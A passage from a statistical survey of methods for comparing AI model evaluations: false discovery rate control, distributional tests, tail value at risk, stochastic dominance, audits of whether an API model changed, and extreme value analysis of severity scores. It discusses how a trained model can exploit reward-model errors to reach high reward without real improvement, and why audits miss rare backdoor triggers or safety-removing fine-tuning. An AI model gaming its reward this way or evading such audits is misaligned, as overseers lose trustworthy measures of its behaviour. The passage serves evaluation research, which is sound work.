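In the list of ten p-values, the limits for *q* = 5% are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. Every p-value is above its limit, so the method flags no prompts, although higher criticism gives evidence of a change at the 5% level. With *q* = 10%, the fourth p-value, 0.04, just meets its limit of 0.04, and the method flags the first four prompts. Galili and colleagues suggest treating as suspect all prompts with p-values up to the one where higher criticism peaks. Here that also gives the first four, but without any guarantee about the share of false alarms.

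*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 166 tests across 26 training runs, and 77 remained significant at *q* = 5%. A false discovery rate of 5% would mean about four false alarms among the 77, but the method does not identify which ones. Its guarantee on the false discovery rate requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent. The paper argues that positive dependence is plausible because tests within a run share questions and a starting model.

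The method can also compare a model before and after an intervention, as Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) did in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. For each of 135 topics, one language model described how the two versions' answers differed. A second model then scored new answers against that description without being told which version wrote them. At *q* = 5%, an average of 108 descriptions passed the test for a model trained on another model's reasoning, and 41 for a model edited to change ten facts. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. But on a different set of prompts, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed for the same model, which had become worse at completing factual sentences. A result of zero therefore applies only to the prompts tested. Pope and colleagues also caution that their method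 examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

Without such a correction, automated searches for behavior patterns can be very unreliable. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports false discovery rates between 40% and 95% when language models proposed patterns in another model's behavior. Because such patterns can overlap in unpredictable ways, the paper replaces p-values with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method for e-values is valid under any form of dependence. It brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target but found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries. Half of those queries went to testing the proposed patterns on new outputs.

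## Comparing whole distributions and their worst parts

The tests described so far require the evaluator to choose a threshold, a weight for the top ranks or a way to combine separate comparisons. A distributional test still involves a choice of this kind. It can respond to any difference between two sets of scores, but it has to reduce that difference to one number, and several standard tests give very little weight to the few worst cases.

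### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Let F_C(x) be the share of control cases that score *x* or less, and F_T(x) the same share in the treated arm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_C(x) − F_T(x)|.

With *n* cases per arm, the gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). In the running example, the true gap at a score of *x* is

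0.02 × (Φ(x) − Φ(x − 5)),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. It is largest at 2.5, where it is just under 0.02. Making the affected cases more severe would not help, because the gap cannot exceed the share of cases that move. It equals the critical value only at about 9,500 cases per arm. Chance variation can push the observed gap higher, so the test reaches 80% power slightly earlier, at roughly 8,500. Comparing averages takes 1,950.

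The Cramér–von Mises test squares the gap at each of the 2n observed scores and averages the results:

T = (n/2) × average of (F_C(x) − F_T(x))².

The average squared gap counts every case equally, so it mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, where most cases fall. In the running example, scores above 3 contribute only about 1% of its expected value. The Anderson–Darling test also averages the squared gaps, but first divides each one by H(x) × (1 − H(x)), where H(x) is the share of all cases, from both arms, that score *x* or less. This product is small at both ends of the distribution, so dividing by it gives the tails more weight.

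Two other distances use the severity scale directly. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two distribution functions:

W = ∫ |F_C(x) − F_T(x)| dx.

When the arms are the same size, the Wasserstein distance W is the average distance between scores of the same rank. In the running example, W is 0.1, which equals the difference in averages because the intervention never lowers a score. If some scores fell and others rose, the averages could be equal even though W was above zero. A squared version, W₂², averages the squares of these distances. In the running example, the worst 2% of ranks contribute about half of W and over 90% of W₂².

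The energy distance compares typical distances between cases:

E = 2 × (average distance between arms) − (average distance within control) − (average distance within treated).

For a single score, the energy distance equals 2∫(F_C(x) − F_T(x))² dx. The integral runs over the severity scale, so a gap between F_C and F_T that persists from 3 to 5 counts even if few cases score in that range. Scores above 3 contribute about 38% of the energy distance in the running example.

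The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends this idea to text and other data that have no natural order. The evaluator describes each output by a list of features, averages the features in each arm, and takes the squared distance between the two averages. The kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are, determines which features are used. The energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel. If a fraction ε of treated outputs changes, the average features move ε times as far as they would if every output changed in the same way, so the MMD is only ε² times as large, or 1/2,500 as large when ε = 0.02. Random variation in the estimated MMD falls in proportion to 1/n, so the required sample again grows as 1/ε².

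For the Wasserstein distance, the energy distance and the MMD, the evaluator can get a p-value by reshuffling the arm labels.

### How tail weighting helps

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies the same critical value at every score, although the observed gap varies much less by chance in the tails than in the middle. With 2,000 cases per arm in the running example, the gap at a score of 3 is 0.0195, about six standard deviations above zero. Yet it is less than half the critical value of 0.043, which has to allow for the larger random gaps near the middle.

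Dividing each gap by its standard deviation before taking the maximum removes this disadvantage. Higher criticism uses the same standardization for p-values. If the evaluator leaves out the most extreme 1% of scores at each end, where the standard deviation is hard to estimate, the critical value is about 3.3 standard deviations and the test needs roughly 1,000 cases per arm. A test that counts scores above a threshold of 3, fixed in advance, needs only 460 cases per arm.

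| Test | Cases that get the most weight | Cases per arm, running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | The middle | 10,000 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The middle | 8,500 |
| Anderson–Darling | Both tails, moderately | 4,000 |
| Energy distance | Wherever the gap covers a wide range of scores | 2,300 |
| Comparison of averages | Extreme scores, in proportion to their size | 1,950 |
| Largest standardized gap | Both tails, strongly | 1,000 |

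Apart from the figure for averages, these are our own rough calculations from large-sample approximations. Three of the five distributional tests need at least twice as many cases as a comparison of averages.

### High quantiles and the average of the worst cases

An evaluator who cares only about the worst outcomes can compare them directly. One option is to compare a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, the score that 95% of cases do not exceed. In the running example, the 95th percentile rises from 1.64 to 1.87, and the 99th rises from 2.33 to 5.00. The 95th percentile rises only slightly because it lies below nearly all the affected cases, and making those cases ten times as severe would not change it. Comparing 95th percentiles takes about 2,250 cases per arm.

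Tail value at risk (TVaR) averages all the scores in the worst stated share, so it also reflects how severe they are. Suppose an evaluator grades 20 outputs from each arm:

Control: 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20.

Treated: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 29, 60.

Both averages are 9. The worst 10% of each arm is two outputs, so the TVaR is (18 + 20) / 2 = 19 in control and (29 + 60) / 2 = 44.5 in treated. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would miss the difference because the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.25, well below the critical value of 0.43. That gap also occurs where the treated scores are lower. The 90th percentile, which is the 18th of the 20 scores, is also misleading because it is 16 in control and only 10 in treated.

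Definitions of TVaR differ slightly. Abhishek and colleagues, who use TVaR as their main safety comparison between models, average every score at or above the quantile. Here, that would include the 18th score and give TVaR values of 18 and 33. With their 901 prompts, the difference between definitions is negligible.

Increasing the share of cases that TVaR covers makes it less sensitive to a rare effect but better at detecting a general one.

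| Worst share averaged | Control | Treated | Cases per arm, running example | Cases per arm if every score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 | 3.36 | 440 | 9,500 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 2.48 | 500 | 5,800 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.80 | 620 | 3,700 |
| 100% (the average) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1,950 | 1,570 |

We calculated these sample sizes from the large-sample variance of TVaR, which is only approximate when the treated arm contains about nine affected cases, as in the first row. A share of 10% or 20% looks like a good compromise. In the running example it needs far fewer cases than the moderate rank tests, such as Stephenson's with *s* = 10, because TVaR uses the size of the jump as well as the order of the scores. For the same reason, a single grading error at the top of the scale can change TVaR substantially.

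TVaR also depends on the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing candidate models by their tail risk, and defines a behavioral tail by the model, the metric and the distribution of prompts together. TVaR measured on deliberately provocative prompts therefore does not describe ordinary use.

### Bootstrap intervals when the tail is thin

Evaluators usually calculate a confidence interval for TVaR by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the observed scores, with replacement, and recalculate the TVaR. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

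For the 20 treated scores above, this interval runs from 8.5 to 60. The score of 60 is missing from 36% of the resamples. It appears at least twice in another 26%, and the TVaR of those resamples is exactly 60. No resample can give a higher value, so the interval cannot extend past the worst output the evaluator saw, although the true TVaR could be much higher.

A larger sample does not remove this problem if the tail still contains only a few cases. At any large sample size, about 37% of resamples omit the worst observation, which affects the result far more when the tail contains five cases than when it contains thousands. The interval can also be too narrow. If a sample from the running example contains no affected cases, the interval for the worst 5% will probably lie near the control value of 2.06 and exclude the true value of 3.36.

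A permutation test of the difference in TVaR keeps its false-positive rate at the chosen level, even in small samples, if the evaluator assigned the arms at random. It needs further assumptions to produce a confidence interval for the size of the difference.

### First- and second-order stochastic dominance

Choosing a share for TVaR is awkward when different shares rank the models differently. Stochastic dominance avoids the choice by requiring one model to do at least as well as the other at every share.

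In first-order dominance, the safer model's severity score is no higher than the other's at any quantile. In the running example, control dominates treated because the intervention only raises scores. In the dataset of 20 outputs, neither arm dominates, because the treated arm scores lower at 18 of the 20 ranks but higher at the top two.

Second-order dominance requires only that the safer model's TVaR be no higher at every share from 0 to 100%. In the small dataset, control passes this test against treated. The worst output scores 20 in control and 60 in treated, and the worst two add up to 38 and 89. The treated total stays higher until all 20 outputs are included, when both totals are 180. Anyone who considers each extra point of severity at least as bad as the last should therefore prefer control or be indifferent between the two.

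Perfect dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample because it has to hold at infinitely many quantiles, so researchers usually measure how badly the data violate it. For first-order dominance, the violation ratio is the share of W₂² that comes from ranks where the supposedly safer model is worse. In the small dataset, the squared differences add up to 1,900. The 18 ranks where control is worse contribute 179, so the violation ratio is 9.4%. With two models, a ratio below 50% favors the supposedly safer one. But 1,600 of the 1,900 comes from the score of 60, so the conclusion would be much weaker without that one output.

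### Ranking language models by dominance

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied these tests to ranking language models. They compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of how closely each answer matched the expected one. They ranked all the models' answers on each measure, combined each answer's ranks into one score, and calculated each model's violation ratio against the other eleven. They estimated standard errors from 1,000 bootstrap resamples and used the Bonferroni method to correct for the number of model pairs.

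The main difference from the usual ranking was the position of Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model from Google. It came last by second-order dominance and sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that counts how often a model beats the others but not by how much. When ChatGPT judged the answers instead, Flan-T5 came 11th by second-order dominance. This gives some support to the lower ranking, though it is only one language model's judgment. ChatGLM ranked higher by second-order dominance, coming second, than by mean win rate, where it came fourth.

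The worst answers may not explain all of Flan-T5's drop in rank. First-order dominance, which compares all the quantiles, already ranked it 11th on the combined score, so most of the drop appeared without giving priority to the worst answers. In a second experiment, on toxic text from five models, first- and second-order dominance ranked the models the same way on the full set of prompts.

Nitsure and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works for a version of their statistic based on distribution functions, with scores confined to a fixed range. Their main analysis uses the quantile version, whose proof they leave to future work. Their existing proof applies as the sample size grows without limit, so it does not guarantee reliable intervals for a few dozen extreme answers.

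Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. They developed a first-order test that compares several metrics at once without combining them into one score. This preserves relationships between metrics, such as a tendency for the least accurate answers to also be the most toxic.

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) examined how much information tail statistics add to an average. Four open models each completed 30,000 text openings, and a classifier rated the completions for toxicity. Zhou counted two models as equivalent in average toxicity if the 95% bootstrap interval for their difference lay entirely within ±0.10 on a logarithmic scale. The limit was ±0.20 for the TVaR of the worst tenth, because TVaR estimates vary more. Three of the six pairs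 were equivalent in average toxicity, but only one of those three was also equivalent in TVaR. The other two had small estimated differences in TVaR, but their intervals extended past the limit, so 3,000 outputs in each model's worst tenth were too few to show whether the models were equally toxic in the tail or slightly different.

On the classifier's original scale from 0 to 1, the average is already close to a tail statistic. In a pilot of 2,000 prompts with one of the models, the average toxicity was 0.0027 and the TVaR of the worst tenth was 0.0206, so the worst tenth contributed about 76% of the total. Zhou focuses mainly on the shape of the tail, but found that shape added no reliable information on these data and considers TVaR and dominance the appropriate choice for them.

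### Has the model behind an API changed?

Distributional tests are also useful when the evaluator has no severity score, or wants to know whether a model has changed at all. Many people use language models through a company's API, which lets them see only the outputs. The company might store the model's weights at lower precision to save money (quantization), add a hidden statistical pattern to the text (watermarking), or update the model without notice.

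*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the MMD to compare outputs from an API with outputs from a reference copy of the model. Its kernel counts the positions at which two outputs to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the models differ, outputs from the same source will agree at more positions than outputs from different sources. In simulations, each test used 25 prompts, an average of ten outputs per prompt from each source, and up to 50 tokens per output. At the 5% level, the median power against quantization and watermarking was 77.4%. The test had much less power against the mildest reduction in precision.

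It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the researchers had trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. A narrow training set can therefore change a model's outputs on unrelated tasks.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 versions of four Llama models that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A large difference did not necessarily mean worse answers, since on a coding benchmark the MMD between two versions explained only 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. *You've Changed* (2025) addresses the same problem by comparing linguistic and psychological features of the text.

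To test for a change in one kind of behavior, an evaluator needs a score for it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score the answers of the old and new versions to each prompt and treat the test as a series of bets. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network, trained on earlier answers, chooses a function φ of the score, and each new prompt multiplies the wealth by

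(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(τ),

where τ is the amount of change the evaluator will tolerate. If the true change is no larger than τ, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The wealth is an e-value, the measure of evidence that Madras and colleagues used for behavior patterns.

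The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. They compared the toxicity of each version with the original's, with τ set to zero. For the Llama model, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Comparing each original with itself produced false positives less than 5% of the time.

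Neither method is suited to detecting rare changes. All the alterations in Gao and colleagues' simulations affected the model's outputs in general. If only 1% of outputs changed, a sample of 250 would contain two or three changed outputs, and the MMD would be one ten-thousandth of its value for the same change to every output. A change confined to one of the 25 prompts would be easier to detect, because averaging over prompts reduces the distance only by a factor of 25. But if a failure occurs on one prompt in a thousand, the 25 prompts will usually not include one that causes it.

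Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for "highly isolated behavioral changes like backdoors", where a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. Such changes are hard to detect because the function φ must stay between −½ and ½, so one prompt can at most double the wealth. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least five affected prompts, even if the network has already learned to bet on them. If one output in 1,000 is affected, 2,000 prompts produce only two affected outputs on average.

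With a positive tolerance τ, the test treats any change that affects few enough outputs as acceptable, however severe those outputs are. Richter and colleagues measure change as the largest difference that any permitted φ can produce between the two versions' averages. If a fraction ε of outputs changes, that difference is less than ε. In one experiment they set τ to 0.0038, the change they measured when they altered only the model's sampling settings. At that tolerance, any change to fewer than 0.38% of outputs counts as acceptable.

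## Extreme value analysis of severity scores

Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the highest severity scores and extends it past the worst one to estimate the risk of even more severe outputs. An average of the worst observed cases provides little information about that risk. Hydrologists and insurers use the method to estimate the size of floods and losses they have not yet seen. The curve also describes how quickly outputs become rarer as severity increases, and some AI researchers have used this rate to compare models or make decisions. The estimates need a lot of data, and they have so far proved fragile when applied to AI severity scores.

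### The generalized Pareto distribution

The evaluator chooses a high threshold *u*, keeps only the exceedances, and subtracts *u* from each to get its excess *y*. Results from the 1970s show that under mild conditions, if *u* is high enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

Pr(S − u > y, given S > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here S is the severity score, σ sets the scale of the excesses, and the tail index ξ determines how slowly the probability falls. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

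| ξ | Probability that the excess is above 10σ | Average excess | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.83σ | Finite |
| 0 | 0.005% | σ | Finite |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 1.33σ | Finite |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 2σ | Infinite |
| 0.75 | 5.8% | 4σ | Infinite |
| 1 | 9.1% | Infinite | Infinite |

When ξ is below zero, severity has a hard maximum, which lies 5σ above the threshold if ξ is −0.2. When ξ is zero, as for the normal distribution, each further step up the scale divides the probability by about the same factor. When ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy and follows a power law, so it takes a *doubling* of a large excess over the threshold to divide the probability by a fixed factor. A score far above everything seen before is then quite likely to occur eventually.

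In the running example, the tail index ξ does not capture the intervention's effect. Unaffected and affected scores both follow normal distributions, so ξ is zero in both arms. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) points out that normal data approach this limit so slowly that the fitted ξ is negative in practice. The paper's formula gives about −0.20 above the 95th percentile and −0.13 above the 99th. In the treated arm, 40% of the scores above the 95th percentile come from affected cases clustered around 5. A generalized Pareto distribution cannot represent this second cluster, so any difference in fitted ξ between the arms would reflect a poor fit.

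### Estimating the tail index

Maximum likelihood chooses the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. For *n* excesses y₁, …, yₙ, the quantity to maximize is

−n log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × [log(1 + ξy₁/σ) + … + log(1 + ξyₙ/σ)].

For any value of the ratio θ = ξ/σ, the best-fitting ξ is the average of log(1 + θyᵢ), so a computer only has to search over θ. In large samples of n exceedances, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n, provided ξ is above −½. With 100 exceedances and a true ξ of zero, the 95% interval is therefore about ±0.20.

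Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator is simpler but works only for heavy tails. The evaluator takes the *k* highest scores, divides every one of them by the same number, the score ranked just below all of them, and averages the logarithms of the results. In the treated arm of the 20-output dataset from the previous section, the four highest scores are 60, 29, 10 and 9, and the next is 8. The estimate is

(log 7.5 + log 3.625 + log 1.25 + log 1.125) / 4 = 0.91.

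The same calculation gives 0.26 for the control arm. Four exceedances are far too few for a real analysis, since the standard error, ξ/√k, is 0.46 for the treated arm. Hill's estimate is also never negative, so a positive value alone is not evidence of a heavy tail.

A more serious problem for severity scores is that Hill's estimate depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every treated score lowers the estimate from 0.91 to 0.15, although the differences between outputs stay the same. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it uses only how far each score exceeds the threshold. However, at a ξ of 0.5 its standard error is three times that of Hill's estimator, so it needs nine times as many exceedances for the same precision.

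Both methods depend heavily on the threshold. One that is too low lets in ordinary scores that do not follow the curve, and one that is too high leaves too few exceedances. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose it. They suggest 20 exceedances as a bare minimum for fitting, and warn that maximum-likelihood estimates can be heavily biased in small samples. If the curve holds above one threshold, it holds above every higher one with the same ξ, so one widely used check is to plot the estimate of ξ against the threshold and look for a flat stretch.

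Estimates of extreme levels can depend strongly on the method used. Belzile and Davison used rainfall records from Padua to estimate the level that summer rain would exceed once in a century. The Hill-based estimate rose steadily as they included more exceedances, while the maximum-likelihood estimate stayed roughly constant.

### Averages under heavy tails

The variance of a score S is infinite when ξ is one half or more, and the average is infinite when ξ is one or more, because the probability of a score above *y* falls roughly as y^(−1/ξ). The average of S is finite only if this probability falls faster than 1/y, and the average of S² only if it falls faster than 1/y².

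A sample still has a finite average and standard deviation, so a statistics program's output doesn't reveal the problem. When ξ is between one half and one, the sample average approaches the true average, but its typical error shrinks as n^(ξ−1) instead of 1/√n. Halving the error normally takes four times as many cases, but it takes 16 times as many with a ξ of 0.75 and about 1,000 times as many with 0.9. The usual 95% interval is also unreliable. Most samples miss the rare scores that contribute much of the true average, so both the average and its standard error come out too low. The ordinary bootstrap fails for the same reason. When ξ is one or more, the true average and TVaR are infinite, and the sample average tends to keep growing as the evaluator adds cases.

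A score with a ceiling, such as a rating from 0 to 10, always has a finite average and variance, so none of this applies literally to it. It matters when severity is measured in money lost or people affected, which have no practical ceiling.

Statisticians can stabilize the average of heavy-tailed data in several ways, but each loses information about the worst cases. Trimming removes a fixed share of the highest scores. In the 20-output dataset, both arms average 9. Without the top two outputs in each arm, the control average is 7.9 and the treated average is 5.1, so the treated arm now looks safer even though it produced the scores of 29 and 60.

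A capped scale counts every score above a limit as equal to the limit. With a cap of 20, the control average stays at 9 and the treated average falls to 6.6. The confidence interval for a capped average is valid in large samples, but an output that scores 60 counts the same as one that scores 20. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about training AI systems on flawed reward signals, gives the example of a stock-trading agent. If developers cap the profits and losses that the agent learns from, it has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than one that just reaches the cap. Capping does less damage when the score is not the real goal, as when researchers train agents on Atari games and routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

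The median of means is a robust alternative that still estimates the true average. The evaluator divides the cases at random into groups, averages each group, and reports the median of those averages. One extreme score can distort the average of only one group. But if an intervention affects one case in 1,000 and each group has 100 cases, about 90% of the groups contain no affected case, and the median will almost never reflect the effect. The method also fails when ξ is one or more, because there is no finite average to estimate.

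Counts above a threshold and rank tests work even when severity scores have no finite mean or variance. They are usually the easier choice for an evaluator who only wants to know whether severe outputs became more common.

### Testing for a difference in tail shape

The standard test divides the difference between the two estimates of ξ by its standard error. For maximum likelihood with *n* exceedances in each arm and similar tails, the standard error is (1 + ξ) × √(2/n). The sample size formula for averages then becomes

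n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²,

where Δξ is the difference to detect. Zhou uses this formula to plan evaluations. Detecting a difference of 0.10 near a ξ of zero takes about 1,570 exceedances per arm. At a 95th-percentile threshold only one output in 20 is an exceedance, so each arm needs 31,400 prompts. A difference of 0.20 takes 7,860 prompts per arm, and one of 0.05 takes 125,600.

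If both tails were known to be heavy, Hill's estimator would need fewer exceedances than maximum likelihood: about 390 per arm instead of 3,530 to detect a difference of 0.10 in ξ when ξ is near 0.5. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) gives a version of the test for several samples, which would suit a comparison of many models. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) shifts the data before comparing two Hill estimates, so that they depend less on where the scale starts.

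These standard errors assume independent arms. If both arms answer the same prompts and the same few prompts produce the extremes in each, the two estimates are positively correlated, so the formula overstates the uncertainty of their difference and the test loses power. *Bootstrap-based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula* (2024) develops a test of equal tail heaviness that allows for such dependence.

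*Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance-Covariate Independence* (Yang, 2026) compares ξ across arms without estimating it. The method assumes a heavy-tailed model in which the probability of a score above *y* is roughly κ × y^(−1/ξ), where κ sets how common extreme scores are. Among cases that exceed a threshold *w*, the share that also exceed 2w is about 2^(−1/ξ), which does not depend on κ. So if both arms have the same ξ, dividing the scores above *w* by *w* and taking logarithms should give the same distribution in both arms, even if one arm produces many more of these scores. The evaluator keeps the highest scores, takes these logarithms, and reshuffles them among the retained cases to get a p-value. The logarithms have a finite mean and variance even when the scores do not. For two arms, Yang's statistic is proportional to the energy distance described in the previous section.

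Yang applied the test to French motor insurance claims. Drivers with a worse claims record had higher large claims, but the test found no significant difference in tail index between drivers. Similarly, an intervention that triples the number of severe outputs, or doubles the severity of each one, changes κ but not ξ. A significant difference in ξ is therefore a much narrower finding than a worse tail. It would show that the ratio between the arms keeps growing at higher severities, which matters a great deal for extrapolation.

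### Zhou's five checks

Zhou asked whether the tail index adds anything to the average and TVaR when evaluators compare language models. The data are the toxicity ratings from the previous section, with 30,000 completions from each of four open models. Before the full run, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models must pass before a difference in ξ counts:

- The average scores are equivalent within a set tolerance.
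- The TVaR of the worst tenth is equivalent within a set tolerance.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances, with 1,570 as the planned number.
- The generalized Pareto curve fits each model's exceedances.
- Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

A pair that passed would show a real difference if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

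Checking the number of exceedances revealed the first false positive. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the inputs of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and its estimated ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The curve fitted well in both conditions. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009 compared with 0.28 in the pilot. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, which gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference. The intervals for the two pilot estimates overlapped widely, so there was reason to doubt the result even without the larger run.

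The second problem came from the classifier, whose scores cannot exceed 1. Above the 95th percentile, the four models had estimates between 0.91 and 1.21. The highest estimate would mean that toxicity has no finite average, which is impossible for a capped score. The fit check rejected the fit for three of the four models. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile lowered Mistral-Nemo's estimate, the highest of the four, to −1.01, because many of its most toxic completions had scores just below 1.

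Zhou replaced each score *s* with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. The curve then fitted all four models above the 99th percentile, with estimates of ξ from −0.18 to almost zero. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, but this holds only for the new scale, because a tail index depends on the scale of the scores. Taking logarithms turns any power-law tail into an exponential one, with a ξ of zero, and for small *s* the transformation is nearly a logarithm. The analysis does show that the original estimates were useless for extrapolation.

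The stability check rejected the third false positive, which appeared at only one threshold. At the 97th percentile, the estimates for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and the pair passed the first four checks. At the 95th, 96th, 98th and 99th percentiles, no pair of models met the criteria. Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, which was larger than the apparent difference between the models.

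In the final comparison, at the 99th percentile, no pair showed a difference in tail shape. Only one of the six pairs, again Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, was equivalent in both average and TVaR. Its tail-shape estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. These results are weak evidence that no difference exists, because in simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per model, Zhou's criteria detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. They reached 80% power at a difference of about 0.15.

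The real comparison had even less power. The 99th percentile of 30,000 outputs leaves about 300 exceedances per model, which is below Zhou's own minimum of 500. At that sample size, even the ordinary test for a difference of 0.10 has only about 25% power. Zhou had planned to use the 95th percentile but switched to the 99th after seeing where the curve fitted, though the conclusion was the same at all five thresholds.

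Zhou also tried scoring the completions by how improbable they were under another language model, but this did no better. The measure has no upper limit, yet the curve did not fit the scores for any model. The highest scores went to computer code, website boilerplate and other odd text, so the tail mixed several kinds of output. Zhou has not yet found a real language-model evaluation in which the tail index passes the checks and adds information. The evidence against using the index comes from one dataset and four fairly small models, but the three errors could easily occur elsewhere.

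### Optimizing against a reward model

Tail shape has a stronger theoretical role in training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, which predicts human ratings. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, they penalize KL divergence, a measure of how much its output probabilities differ from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

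Suppose the original model produces an answer with a reward above *t* with probability t⁻³, a power law with a ξ of 1/3. One answer in a billion then has a reward above 1,000. If training raises that share to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.013. If training instead raises the share of answers with rewards above one million to one in a million, the average reward rises by the same amount with a divergence below 0.00003. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, a similar gain requires a divergence of about 1 at either reward level. Under a heavy tail, then, a model can reach a very high average reward while staying almost identical to the original, and if the extreme rewards are errors, its answers are no better than before.

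The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues caution that training may not produce them. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no ceiling. Their definition of a heavy tail is broader than a positive ξ. It includes the log-normal distribution, whose ξ is zero, so an estimate of ξ near zero does not rule out the problem.

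They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. For random token strings, the Hill estimate for one reward model was about 0.20 at high thresholds, which they considered ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. They concluded that current reward models were probably light-tailed. They noted that training against small reward models had still lowered true quality in earlier experiments, and suggested that the errors there were not independent of quality.

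Later work has moved from training to selection, in which a system generates *N* answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail separately for each prompt and select more cautiously when it is heavy. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail "heavy" when many answers are close to the maximum, which corresponds to a strongly negative ξ in the terms above. Their method often did better than fixed rules on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. However, it applies Hill's formula to only the top √*N* answers (seven when *N* is 50), and they acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy when *N* is below 50.

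Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Whether or Where?* how the quality of the selected answer changes as *N* grows, when true quality has a ceiling and the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, it approaches the best possible quality. With exponential tails on both sides, it levels off. With power-law errors, it eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer. But if bad answers have the most variable errors, the selected answer can be worse than a randomly chosen one even when the errors are normal.

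Gui and colleagues examined real data from 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth by reward were correct less often than average. The spread of the highest scores was no better than guessing at predicting where a limit on *N* would help. Checking whether the highest-scoring answers were correct predicted this very well, as did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers. Unlike the spread of the scores, both of these measures require the evaluator to know which answers are correct.

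## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, an ordinary evaluation will probably find none in either arm, and both arms will have the same upper limit on their failure rates. An evaluator can estimate such a rate without millions of outputs in two ways. The evaluator can measure how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, then extrapolate to the much larger number of prompts in deployment, or can sample outputs in a way that makes failures common, then correct the estimate for the change in sampling. Either estimate can be wrong by a large factor without any sign of it in the data, which is a particular problem when comparing two arms.

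### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

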